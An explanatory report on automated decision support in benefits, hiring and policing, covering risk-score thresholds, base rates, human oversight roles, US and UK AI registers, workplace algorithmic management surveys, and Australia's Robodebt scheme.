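# Automated Decision Support and the Decisions That Need Oversight

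## What is automated decision support?

Automated decision support is the use of computer output, such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation, to help someone make a decision about another person. Benefits offices use it to select claims for fraud checks. Employers use it to shortlist applicants for interview, and police have used it to sort suspects by their estimated risk of reoffending. Many of these decisions are consequential, meaning that they materially affect someone's rights, income, home, health, education or liberty. The organisation usually names a person as the decision-maker, and much of the law and research on the subject concerns how far that person actually makes the decision.

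Automated decision-making is the use of computation to make, or help make, a decision about a person. Decision support is the kind in which the computer's output goes to a person, who should consider it before deciding. Public bodies define these terms differently. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which explains the rules for federal departments, counts a decision as partially automated when a system gives an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation, even if the officer makes the final decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, distinguishes the terms more sharply. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes decision-support systems as those that recommend without making the final decision, but adds that a recommendation already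 rests on a series of automated steps, such as working out which data are relevant and what to infer from them. A person who accepts the result mainly because a machine produced it has, in effect, left the decision automated. One practical advantage of the broader Canadian usage is that nobody has to settle how influential an output was before calling the process automated.

### Fixed rules and estimates

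Some automated decisions apply a fixed rule. The Canadian guide gives the example of software that limits a programme to people aged 18 or over because the regulations clearly require it. The software doesn't estimate anything, so its answer is correct unless the date of birth is wrong or the software has a bug.

A probabilistic system makes estimates from past cases, so it can be wrong about an individual even when every input is correct and the code runs as designed. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain this with car insurance. An insurer sees that bright red sports cars have more accidents than other cars, and quotes a high price to an applicant who owns one but is a very skilled driver. The group's record doesn't fit this applicant. More details about the applicant would let the insurer use a narrower group for comparison, but the price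 would still be based on a group.

Fixed rules can fail in their own way, by leaving no place for a fact that matters. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan retell the case of an automated assessment for state-funded care that included a question about foot problems. The assessor recorded none, because the person was an amputee. The distinction between rules and estimates is also not the same as the distinction between simple software and AI. The Canadian directive covers rule-based software too, whenever the rules substitute for an officer's judgment, but excludes plain calculations and criteria already fixed by law.

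Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe three things that an organisation can automate. It can translate rules that officials wrote by hand into code. It can copy people's informal judgment from their past decisions, as essay-grading software copies teachers' marks. Or it can have a computer search old data for whatever predicts some outcome, such as repayment of a loan, and build the rule from that. Copying judgment and predicting outcomes both produce estimates, and they are easy to confuse. Where no objective record of the outcome exists, as can happen in fraud detection, a model that supposedly predicts the outcome is actually copying human judgment.

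### One claim, from old files to an outcome

Dana, an invented claimant, has lost her job and asks an invented benefits office for an advance on her first payment. The office's real counterpart is the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs a model on requests for advances of Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes or out of work. DWP's public record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the model. DWP paid 1.4 million such advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion.

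The system that handles Dana's request was built from past requests. A data team at the office chose which years to use and which details to keep from each request, such as the age of the bank account and the time at the current address. Then somebody had to decide which requests counted as fraud. Each past request is marked fraudulent or honest. This mark is called its label, and deciding how to assign it is probably the most important step that outsiders never see. Requiring a criminal conviction would be strict, and very few requests would qualify. Dana's office chose an easier method and labelled a request fraudulent if a caseworker had refused it on suspicion. The model therefore estimates the chance that a caseworker would refuse a request, which is close to the chance of fraud only if caseworkers were usually right. Past requests that nobody checked were labelled honest, whether or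 not they were.

DWP's arrangement is partly similar. The model's target comes from the recorded outcomes of past advances. The department's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a flag as correct if a human decision-maker then denied the payment.

Next, a developer, who may work for the office (the deployer) or an outside supplier, chose a type of model and fitted it to the labelled files. Fitting means adjusting the weight on each detail until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. When Dana's details are entered, the model produces a score of 0.27. If the model is sound, about 27 in every 100 requests with that score would earn the fraud label. The score depends on all the choices the data team and the developer made earlier, although no one chose 0.27 for Dana.

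A score has no effect on a request until someone decides what should happen at that score. The managers of Dana's office set a threshold of 0.2, and requests that score above it go to a person for checking. Dana's request therefore joins the review queue, while a request with a score of 0.19 goes straight to payment. DWP works in much the same way, with requests above the threshold going to staff. Its model has been in use since around 2022, according to an article in Counsel, a magazine for barristers.

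Whoever runs the queue also decides how to staff it, which determines how long Dana waits, and how to design it, which determines what the caseworker knows on opening her file. An office could print the score at the top of the page, but DWP gives its employees no risk rating, does not tell them that the model produced the referral, and mixes control cases in with the high-risk ones. The department says these measures guard against human bias.

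The caseworker reads Dana's evidence, phones her, and approves the advance. Dana was honest, and the flag delayed her payment. For DWP's real claimants in the same position, the median delay was one day, while requests that no fraud control had picked out were paid the same day. A refusal would have harmed Dana far more than the delay did. DWP says claimants it refuses can appeal or ask for an advance again. Whether the office approves or refuses an advance, the result goes back into its files, and becomes a label for training if the office refits the model on them.

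### Where to put the threshold

The threshold depends on which mistake the office thinks is worse. Let *p* be the probability that a request is fraudulent. Let F be the loss from a false positive, an honest request that the system flags, and let M be the loss from a missed case, a fraudulent request that goes through. Suppose for simplicity that correct results cause no loss.

If the office flags the request, it makes a mistake only when the request is honest, which has probability 1 − *p*. The expected cost of flagging is therefore (1 − *p*) × F. If the office lets the request through, it makes a mistake only when the request is fraudulent, and the expected cost is *p* × M. Flagging is the cheaper course when

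(1 − *p*) × F < *p* × M

Adding *p* × F to both sides gives F < *p* × (F + M), and so

*p* > F / (F + M)

If a missed fraud is four times as bad as a false positive, then F = 1 and M = 4, and the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. Dana's score is 0.27, so flagging her request has an expected loss of 0.73 and letting it through has an expected loss of 1.08. The rule therefore flags it. At a score of 0.1, the expected losses would be 0.9 and 0.4, and the request should go through.

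Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the general version of this result, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives it in the form above. Elkan noted that, as a consequence, it can be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true, as when a bank declines a large card payment that is probably legitimate. In the same way, the rule flags Dana's request even though it is 73% likely to be honest.

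Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the numbers that go into the formula. F and M need not be sums of money; Elkan mentions wasted time and the severity of an illness. The public bears the loss from a missed fraud, while Dana bears much of the harm from a false positive. The formula produces a threshold for any F, even one that leaves out the harm to Dana. An office that counts only its own losses will set F to the value of half an hour of a caseworker's time, which lowers the threshold.

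Costs also differ from case to case. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* notes that each case can then have its own threshold. Suppose a false positive costs £50 in total and a missed fraud costs the whole advance. For an advance of £1,000, the threshold is 50/1,050, or about 0.05. For an advance of £100, it is 50/150, or about 0.33, so Dana's 0.27 would no longer put her in the queue.

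Sometimes nobody chooses the threshold, because software for building these models comes with one already set. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a manual page for the widely used programming library scikit-learn, gives the default as a probability of 0.5 and warns that it is most likely not the best one for the task. The formula gives 0.5 when F equals M, so an office that leaves the default alone is acting as though wrongly flagging an honest claimant and missing a fraud were equally bad, whether or not anyone there believes it.

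The rule also needs *p* to be a real probability. *To do or not to do* (2021) states that the estimates must be calibrated, so that cases with a score of 0.2 turn out positive about 20% of the time. Many models put cases in roughly the right order but give scores that are far off as probabilities. One common cause is training data with a different base rate from the real cases. Because fraud is rare, for example, a developer may fit the model to a set of files with equal numbers of fraudulent and honest requests. If only 2% of real requests are fraudulent, and nothing else differs between the old files and the new requests, Elkan's correction for the change in base rate turns a raw score of 0.9 into a probability of about 0.16, which is below the 0.2 threshold.

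Limits on staff also affect the threshold, independently of F and M. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) builds such a limit into the choice of threshold. In Dana's office, for example, managers might raise the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 to shorten a queue that has grown too long. That may be the best use of the staff they have, but it treats claimants as if a missed fraud were no worse than a false positive. If the old costs were right, frauds worth checking will go unchecked.

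### Why most flags can be wrong

In a hypothetical example, an office receives 100,000 claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. Its system flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,500 flags, 1,600 are correct, or just under 25%. The share is this low even though the system catches four frauds in five and wrongly flags only one honest claimant in twenty, because honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1. With the same error rates, 80% of flags would be correct if 20% of claims were fraudulent, and about 7% would be correct if 0.5% were.

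With F = 1 and M = 4, the office is better off using the system by its own reckoning, even though three in four flags are wrong. Flagging nobody would cost 8,000, because the office would miss all 2,000 frauds. Using the system costs 6,500, of which 4,900 comes from false positives and 1,600 from the 400 missed frauds. This leaves out the cost of building and running the system. Overall accuracy would have been a useless guide here, because the system classifies 94.7% of claims correctly, while an office that flagged nobody would be right about 98% of them.

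The same arithmetic applies to published claims of effectiveness. DWP reports that its model is 2.9 times more effective at finding fraudulent advances than a random sample. The invented system finds fraud at about twelve times the rate of random selection, yet most of the people it flags are honest. A ratio of 2.9 would mean that about 6% of flags are right if 2% of requests are fraudulent, or 58% if 20% are. DWP also relies on its own staff's conclusions to determine which advances were fraudulent.

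In a queue like the invented one, a good caseworker will approve most of the flagged claims. A caseworker who treats each flag as a finding of fraud will refuse thousands of honest people. This is why automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output when other evidence shows it to be wrong, matters so much in this field.

### Five ways an output enters a decision

An automated system can select cases, rank them, recommend a result, set a default, or make the decision. How much a person can still decide depends heavily on which of these the system does, and also on what happens to the people whose cases nobody reviews.

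Dana's case was selected for review because of her score. The Canadian guide lists another example of selection, a tool that filters job applicants and passes the top performers on to interview. Dana faced a delay because she was selected, but a job applicant who isn't selected is rejected without any interviewer considering the file.

Ranking keeps everybody on the list but affects how soon staff reach them. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes a model that predicts whether a message from a benefit claimant may indicate a risk of harm, so that staff can answer the urgent ones sooner. A low-ranked message has to wait even if staff get through the whole list, and it may get no answer if they run out of time every day.

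Some automated systems recommend a decision, such as approving or denying an application, to the person who must make it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) cites the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed in 2017. The tool classified people as being at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending, and officers made the final decision between custody and rehabilitation.

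Some automated outputs set a default, which takes effect unless someone acts to change it. Big Brother Watch, a British privacy campaign group, describes risk scores that set how much evidence a person must give the council to get benefits. Officials might ask a low-scoring claimant only for copies of documents, while a high-scoring claimant must provide originals and may also face phone calls and home visits. This kind of output determines how much work one claimant must do to get the same money as another, but not whether either is entitled to it.

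An output decides when no person acts between the computation and the result. This is the easiest of the five to define, but the line can still blur in real systems. DWP states that its advances model involves no automated decision-making and that a human makes all payment decisions. The same record compares the requests that the model flags with requests that are "approved automatically". Both descriptions make sense when the two groups are considered separately. For flagged requests, the score selects and an employee decides. For a request that no control picks out, a low score is part of what lets the payment go through without an employee. Few claimants will object to getting their money the same day, but employees have no chance to catch any fraud missed in that group.

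The categories are hard to separate elsewhere too. In a consultation on its directive, the Government of Canada conceded that the distinction between recommending a decision and making one "is not clear", and that the word "recommend" had obscured its intention to cover any system that influences the process. Laws differ on how much influence should trigger legal duties.

### A gate or a switch

The term "human in the loop" can refer to either of two roles, which *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes by the person's causal role in the decision. A person is a gate if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A person is a switch if the process produces decisions by default and the person, from outside it, can stop or change them. If a gate were away for a week, claims would pile up, whereas decisions would continue without a switch.

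If a decision needs someone's signature to take effect, that person is a gate, even if signing has become routine. Baum and Laux point to two neighbouring levels on a well-known scale of automation. At one, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At the next, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out. The two levels are only a small step apart on the scale, but if the human doesn't respond, the computer does nothing at the first level and carries out the full action at the second.

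In Dana's office, the caseworker is a gate for flagged requests, but unflagged requests have no gate. If a manager samples the unflagged requests once a month and adjusts the system when something looks wrong, the manager is a switch, but acts too late for anybody in the sample because the money has already gone out. Baum and Laux distinguish corrections by their timing. Someone who can step in before an output takes effect can change the result for the person affected. Periodic review and limits set in advance, such as the 0.2 threshold, change only later results.

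Neither position guarantees that the person exercises judgment. A caseworker can click "approve" on every file and still be a required step in the process. Baum and Laux go further and argue that oversight belongs by definition to the outside position, and requires someone with the preparation and real capacity to intervene. The EDPS defines oversight more loosely, as active involvement in monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and intervening if necessary. A diligent caseworker could well meet that definition. The argument for the stricter view is that a person who must act for the process to run is part of it and may lack the distance to judge it. However, many offices have nobody else to do the job. Baum and Laux accept this, and allow one person to hold both roles. They suggest giving someone at another level of the organisation the job of looking at patterns across many cases,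 and designing the system to show where the operator's judgment departs from an independent benchmark.

DWP does something similar when it sends its decision-makers a random sample of low-risk requests along with the high-risk ones, partly to monitor the frauds that the model misses. A caseworker who saw only flagged requests could not find those frauds.

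## How far has it spread beyond trivial uses?

People who call for more oversight usually start from the claim that probabilistic systems now make or support more consequential decisions than they used to. *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, lists landlords, employers, courts, insurance companies, police and government agencies among those using AI for decisions that may affect people's rights, but it gives no counts. Government registers and workplace surveys do give counts, which are good evidence that consequential use is common but much weaker evidence that it is growing.

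### The serious uses came early

People probably encounter probabilistic systems most often in spam filters and film recommendations. Mistakes there do little harm, since a reader can retrieve a misfiled message from the spam folder and a viewer can pick another film. The same methods can score a benefit claim or a job application, but a false positive there may leave someone without a month's rent or an interview, and the person may never find out why.

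These methods were applied to some serious decisions decades before they were used for trivial tasks such as filtering spam. In 1928 the American sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. He compared them on 21 facts in their files, such as work record and type of offence, and gave a man one point for every fact on which men like him had broken parole less often than average. More points meant a lower predicted risk of breaking parole. Illinois began using predictions of this kind in its parole work in the 1930s.

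Credit scoring followed in the 1950s, when the firm Fair, Isaac and Company began selling lenders formulas for calculating a score from a loan application. By the late 1990s, American mortgage lenders routinely used such scores. Medicine had similar scores, including some from the 1980s that used age, blood pressure and other measurements to estimate an intensive-care patient's chance of dying.

Machine learning let developers use far more details about each case, and it brought scoring to organisations that had never employed an actuary. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has scored calls to its child-protection hotline since 2016, Durham's police began using their reoffending tool a year later, and employers can now buy software that ranks applicants. Consumer lenders, however, have used statistical scores for so long that the share of decisions involving them has little room to grow, even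 if lenders keep replacing the models. Any recent spread is therefore more likely to be in public agencies and workplaces.

### The US inventory

The US government publishes a yearly inventory of AI in federal agencies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises the agencies, sets the rules. Each entry is a use case, which OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, buys or uses AI to advance its mission, improve decisions or benefit the public. An entry can therefore be a model that scores thousands of people a day or an experiment that two engineers are still building.

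The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 individual use cases, but reports disagree on how fast it grew. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105%, from 1,757 the year before. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, gives 69%. The two articles use different totals for 2024. PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* reports 2,133 use cases for 2024, and growth from that base is 69%.

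Even the lower rate overstates how much AI use grew. NASA's reported use cases rose from 18 to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither its strategy nor its actual use had changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). NASA had started to report research and development projects that it used to leave out. Excluding NASA from both years lowers the growth rate to about 51%.

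| What is compared | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All use cases, smaller 2024 total | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| All use cases, larger 2024 total | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| The same, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |
| Uses flagged as riskier (the test changed) | 351 | 445 | 27% |

Better reporting probably explains some of the remaining 51% too. The Department of Energy's entries rose by 330%, to 340, and its inventory had also jumped in 2023 after a clarification of what counted as research. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by GAO, which audits for Congress, follows the same 11 agencies over time. Their AI use cases rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. New agencies joining the count can't explain that growth, though more thorough reporting by the existing ones could. Nearly half of the increase was in generative AI, which went from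 32 uses to 282.

Agencies must list projects in development, pilots, live systems and systems retired since the last inventory, so an entry may not be in operation. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611 entries, just over half.

Most entries also have nothing to do with decisions about a person. The "high-impact" label is the best guide to those that might, since agencies must apply it when AI output is the principal basis for certain decisions or actions with serious effects. In 2025 it covered 445 use cases, or 12.3% of the inventory. The comparable group in 2024 was 351, or 16.5%, but the test then was easier to meet, because agencies had to flag a use affecting rights or safety if the AI controlled or "significantly influence[d]" the outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries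 across the two years by agency and name. Among those flagged in 2024, 175 kept a label and 32 lost it, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, while eight uses gained one. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

The group grew by 94, although the stricter test should have shrunk it if nothing else had changed. This is some, though not strong, evidence of a real increase in serious uses, because agencies were reporting more uses of every kind and each agency judges its own systems. Agencies placed a further 110 uses in a new category for those presumed to be high-impact but which the agency itself judged not to be.

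The high-impact label also covers more than the decisions this report is mainly about. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, accounts for 215 of the 445 uses with that label. A tool that helps a doctor read a scan can matter enormously to the patient without deciding whether anyone gets a benefit or a job.

The inventory does not cover the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, or AI that forms part of a national security system at other agencies. An agency can also withhold an entry from the public version where the law allows, but not to avoid embarrassment. OMB lets agencies report twenty common office uses collectively, including sorting incoming email, booking travel, unlocking a phone by face recognition and summarising long reports. An agency where thousands of employees summarise documents with AI can therefore report that use once. Any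 of these uses that qualifies as high-impact still needs its own entry, but this depends on someone noticing, for example, that a caseworker now mainly reads the AI summary of a long report.

### The British register

The UK counts something closer to consequential decisions. Public bodies describe their tools using a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), and the government publishes the completed records online. According to the official guidance, *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*, a tool is in scope if it significantly influences a decision-making process with public effect, or if it interacts directly with the public. The first criterion can include statistical models that aren't usually called AI, and the second includes chatbots that answer questions but make no decisions.

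*Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on the official Data in Government blog, counted 59 records in the register in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous twelve months. The government launched the standard in November 2021, so only six records were added in its first two and a half years. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports 125 records by spring 2026, and a later unofficial tally, Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, found 136 from 73 public bodies.

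The register grew from six entries to 136 in about two years, but nearly all of that growth could come from departments publishing more records rather than using more tools. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments, then promised to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March of that year. It met that promise, so a good part of the increase was a backlog of tools already running. DWP's advances model, for example, was running well before the push to publish, but a count of published records shows it as new in the year its record went online.

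The published records have large omissions. The end-of-2025 promise covered departments but not the public bodies attached to them, which must publish only if they deliver public services or deal directly with the public. Beyond central government, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages organisations to take part, so a council that scores benefit claimants may not appear. There are also exemptions. Ministers do not have a fuller list either. In *Government Departments*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Murray (2026) said that no single mandated mechanism "centrally tallies every operational tool".

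The Netherlands and Canada also have registers, but their entries can't simply be added to the British and American totals because their scopes differ. The Dutch register, which opened in December 2022, takes entries from municipalities as well as ministries and includes rule-based algorithms along with AI. Canada's first federal register, published in November 2025, covers only AI at federal institutions. A fixed-rule eligibility check could therefore appear in the Dutch register but not in the Canadian one.

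Australia shows how much information can be missing without a comparable register. In October 2025, the country's information regulator searched the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. OAIC's *Australian Information Commissioner highlights improved transparency and integrity for government agencies* describes the review. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that for 74% of the agencies, public information did not reveal any use of the technology. Some of these agencies may not automate decisions, so the 74% figure doesn't measure concealment. But an outsider could have learned very little from the websites about how many systems the agencies were using.

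### Four in ten workers, nine in ten managers

People repeatedly cite two figures in arguments about workplace automation in the United States: that about four in ten workers get their schedules or assignments from automated systems, and that 90% of managers say their firms use tools to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. A National Law Review article about California's new law on automated discipline and dismissal opens with both.

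*Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2024) reports a YouGov online survey of 1,273 employed American adults, conducted in July 2024 with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. The questionnaire told respondents that some workers have schedules and tasks assigned "automatically by computer applications", then asked, to the best of their knowledge, "how regularly are your schedules or tasks assigned automatically?" About 34% said their schedules were assigned this way some or all of the time, and 32% said the same of their tasks. In total, 39.6% said so of at least one.

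Much of that total depends on the phrase "some or all of the time," since only 16% said that a system always set their schedule and 15% that it always assigned their tasks. The wording also doesn't distinguish estimates from fixed rules. A shop whose rota software gives everybody alternate Saturdays would count, and so would a delivery firm that predicts demand and cuts shifts to match. Schedules can be consequential, since an hourly worker's income depends on them, but the survey doesn't show how many of the 39.6% are in that position.

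The National Law Review article also overstates what the figure shows. It describes the four in ten as receiving their schedules or assignments from systems that "screen, rank, discipline, and terminate them", but the question behind the figure did not cover any of those four actions.

Hertel-Fernandez points out that workers may also overestimate or underestimate their employer's use of automated tools. Unionised workers were 82% more likely than others to report regular automated assignment. His later report for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), leaves open whether they experience more of it or just know more about it, because union contracts can require employers to disclose such tools. Among Black workers, 52% reported automated scheduling, compared with 46% of Hispanic workers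 and 30% of White workers. Hertel-Fernandez attributes these differences to the jobs and industries in which they work.

The 90% comes from a survey by Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises the results. The OECD defines algorithmic management as the use of technological tools to fully or partly automate a manager's tasks, including collecting data about workers even if nobody processes it. The researchers listed 15 uses, including recording working time, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had at least one. The tools need not involve AI, and the OECD attributes the high overall rates to the breadth of the definition.

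That caveat matters more in some countries than in others. In the four European countries surveyed, 79% of managers reported at least one tool, but only 35% reported a tool for evaluating workers, the kind most likely to affect pay or dismissal. In Japan the figures were 40% and 11%. Across all six countries, 14% reported a tool for sanctioning poor performance. In the United States, the rate was about 90% even for evaluation tools, and more than three-quarters of managers said their firms had tools for at least ten of the 15 uses. A loose definition alone doesn't explain the difference between countries. American firms may have gone much further, or American managers may be more willing to say yes when given a list of software functions. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right. Many of the functions, such as keeping a leaderboard, require only addition and sorting.

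Forty per cent of workers and 90% of managers can both be right in reporting automation, because they are describing different things. A manager reports it if the firm has a tool, even one that applies to a single warehouse, while a worker reports it only if it affects their own rota or tasks and they know about it.

Other surveys mostly measure monitoring, which produces data that could inform decisions, but they don't show whether anyone uses it that way. In the American Job Quality Survey of early 2025, which reached 18,429 adults, about 42% of employees said that their employer or client used technology to monitor their performance at least a little, and 17% weren't sure. The 42% figure is probably the most reliable in the group, because the question is narrower than the OECD's, the sample is large, and the result is close to the 37% who reported productivity monitoring to Hertel-Fernandez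 a few months earlier. *Computer in command* (2024), by the European think tank FEPS and Nordic partners, gives a much higher figure, with 76% of workers in sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing experiencing some form of algorithmic management. But that survey covered union members in four Nordic countries, and the 76% refers to sectors where one would expect algorithmic management to be common.

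None of these figures cover hiring, because all 15 of the OECD's uses and the question about schedules and tasks concern people who already have the job. Rejected applicants could not reliably report whether software was used, since the employer may never tell them that it sorted the applications.

Lending, insurance and renting raise similar difficulties. It is easy to establish that a lender uses credit scores, but that doesn't show how much weight the score carried in a given refusal. American insurance regulators have surveyed insurers about machine learning, one line of business at a time, but a company that uses it only in marketing can truthfully report using it. A patient needs to know whether a model helped turn down the claim. For renting, the useful figures would be the share of applications in which a landlord saw a score or recommendation and how often the landlord went against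 it, neither of which can be learned from a list of companies selling tenant screening reports.

### One entry, a million decisions

DWP's advances model has one record in the British register, even though the department pays more than a million advances a year. A chatbot that gives a government office's opening hours would also have one record.

In the American inventory too, and on a larger scale, the number of entries is a poor measure of an agency's influence over people's lives. The Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits to tens of millions of people, reported 17 uses in service delivery and benefits processing. Brookings gives this as 52% of the agency's entries, which implies a total of about 33. NASA has 425 entries, about thirteen times as many.

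The number of entries in a register can fall while the number of scored decisions rises. Suppose an office has three systems, each scoring 1,000 claims a year. It shuts down two and runs the third on all 100,000 claims the office receives each year. The register drops from three entries to one, while scored decisions rise from 3,000 to 100,000 a year. Organisations commonly consolidate in this way by buying one large product to replace several small ones.

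Testing the original claim properly requires knowing how many decisions of a given kind an organisation made in a year, in how many of them a probabilistic output was present, and whether it made any difference. Public bodies often publish the total number of decisions, and the number with an output present is usually in their computer logs. Whether the output made a difference is the hardest to establish, because that requires knowing what the official would have decided without it, and even a carefully completed register entry can't show that.

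### Where a trend can be measured

Automated decision support is well past the experimental stage in consequential decisions. US federal agencies have labelled 445 uses high-impact under a narrow test, British departments have published records of tools that significantly influence public decisions, and a substantial minority of American workers believe that software sets their shifts or tasks at least some of the time. These are minimums or rough estimates, but even if any of them were far off, a great many people would still be affected.

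Growth is harder to establish. The best evidence from the registers is the rise in high-impact uses under a stricter test and the near-doubling across the same 11 agencies, but better reporting could account for an unknown part of both. Neither the 2024 worker survey nor the OECD survey has an earlier round with the same questions. Market research firms have reported steep increases. Gartner, for example, found that large businesses' use of electronic monitoring had doubled since the start of the pandemic. However, Hertel-Fernandez notes that such private-sector research often lacks transparent methods.

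Hertel-Fernandez also reports one of the few long-term comparisons, which comes from surveys of union organisers. The share of union elections in which employers used electronic surveillance rose from 14% in 1999–2003 to 32% in 2016–2021. However, watching workers during a union campaign is very different from scoring a benefit claim or an application for a flat.

The history shows that the share of decisions about benefits, jobs, loans, insurance or tenancies that involve a probabilistic output has risen since 1928. It has very likely risen since 2016 too, given how many agencies and employers have acquired such systems since then. These registers and surveys don't record that share for any two years, so nobody can use them to say whether it has gone up by a tenth or tripled.

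## Why does the spread create a need for oversight?

The usual argument for oversight doesn't depend on whether automated decisions have grown by a tenth or tripled. It depends on how the systems go wrong. Officials and managers have always made some bad decisions about people, and there are ordinary ways of correcting them. A claimant appeals, a supervisor notices something odd, or a court awards damages. The argument is that automation weakens these corrections, so somebody has to go looking for errors instead of waiting for them to surface. It has four premises:

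1. One error repeats across many people, because the same system handles all their cases.
2. The target that a system predicts is often a stand-in for what matters, so an accurate system can still pick the wrong people.
3. The people affected cannot see or contest the reasoning.
4. Vendor, agency and official divide the responsibility, so none of them has to answer for the result.

Each of the four premises rules out a different way of correcting errors, so losing one weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it. If errors were scattered, appeals could deal with them one at a time. If systems predicted exactly what mattered, a developer could find most faults by measuring accuracy. If people could see and challenge the reasoning, they could defend themselves. If a single body clearly had to answer for the outcome, it would have its own reasons to check for errors. The evidence for the four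 premises is uneven, and some of it suggests that the third and fourth are overstated.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for a scheme in which Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) pursued people for benefits it believed it had overpaid. It began with pilots in 2015 and ran until 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with legal powers to compel evidence, later investigated it and published its *Report* (2023). Most of the facts here come from the Commission's overview, which the law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length.

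DHS had compared its records with the tax office's for years. When an employer reported more income than the recipient had declared, the mismatch could prompt a manual review. Each year, compliance officers reviewed the roughly 20,000 files that looked most likely to involve an overpayment. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to give exact pay details.

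Robodebt removed the officer from most of this. DHS sent the recipient a letter asking them to go online and explain the mismatch. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it, or agreed that the employer's figure was right, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year. In any fortnight where the averaged income exceeded what the recipient could earn on full benefit, the system treated the difference as an overpayment and raised a debt.

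The law, however, based entitlement on what a person actually earned each fortnight. Take Lee, an invented student who earns A$1,200 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then stops work and claims benefit for the other 13. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight. While on benefit, Lee correctly reports no income and owes nothing. The employer correctly tells the tax office that Lee earned A$15,600 that year. The calculation, working as designed, spreads this over 26 fortnights at A$600 each, so Lee appears to have hidden A$600 in every fortnight on benefit. The apparent overpayment is (600 − 150) × 0.5 = A$225 a fortnight, or A$2,925 over 13 fortnights, and DHS added a 10% penalty.

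This calculation would not have harmed people with steady full-time jobs, but they were not the people most likely to be on benefits. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an expert who reported to the Commission notes that students were particularly at risk because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

The government had identified 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. In September 2016, DHS went from a trial with around 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, as many people as its officers used to review in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had been through the online system. DHS could have predicted this, since only about 40% of the people in its 2015 pilots had made contact, and averaging was applied directly when people didn't respond.

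The government received many warnings about averaging. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for the policy, advised that it might not be consistent with the law. In response, the proposal that went to Cabinet omitted any mention of averaging. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, later set aside individual debts because an average could not prove what a person had earned. DHS corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. In August 2018 a law firm's draft advice concluded that the practice was not permissible, and the departments never had the advice finalised. The government gave way in November 2019, after two people had taken their cases to the Federal Court and the Solicitor-General had advised against the practice.

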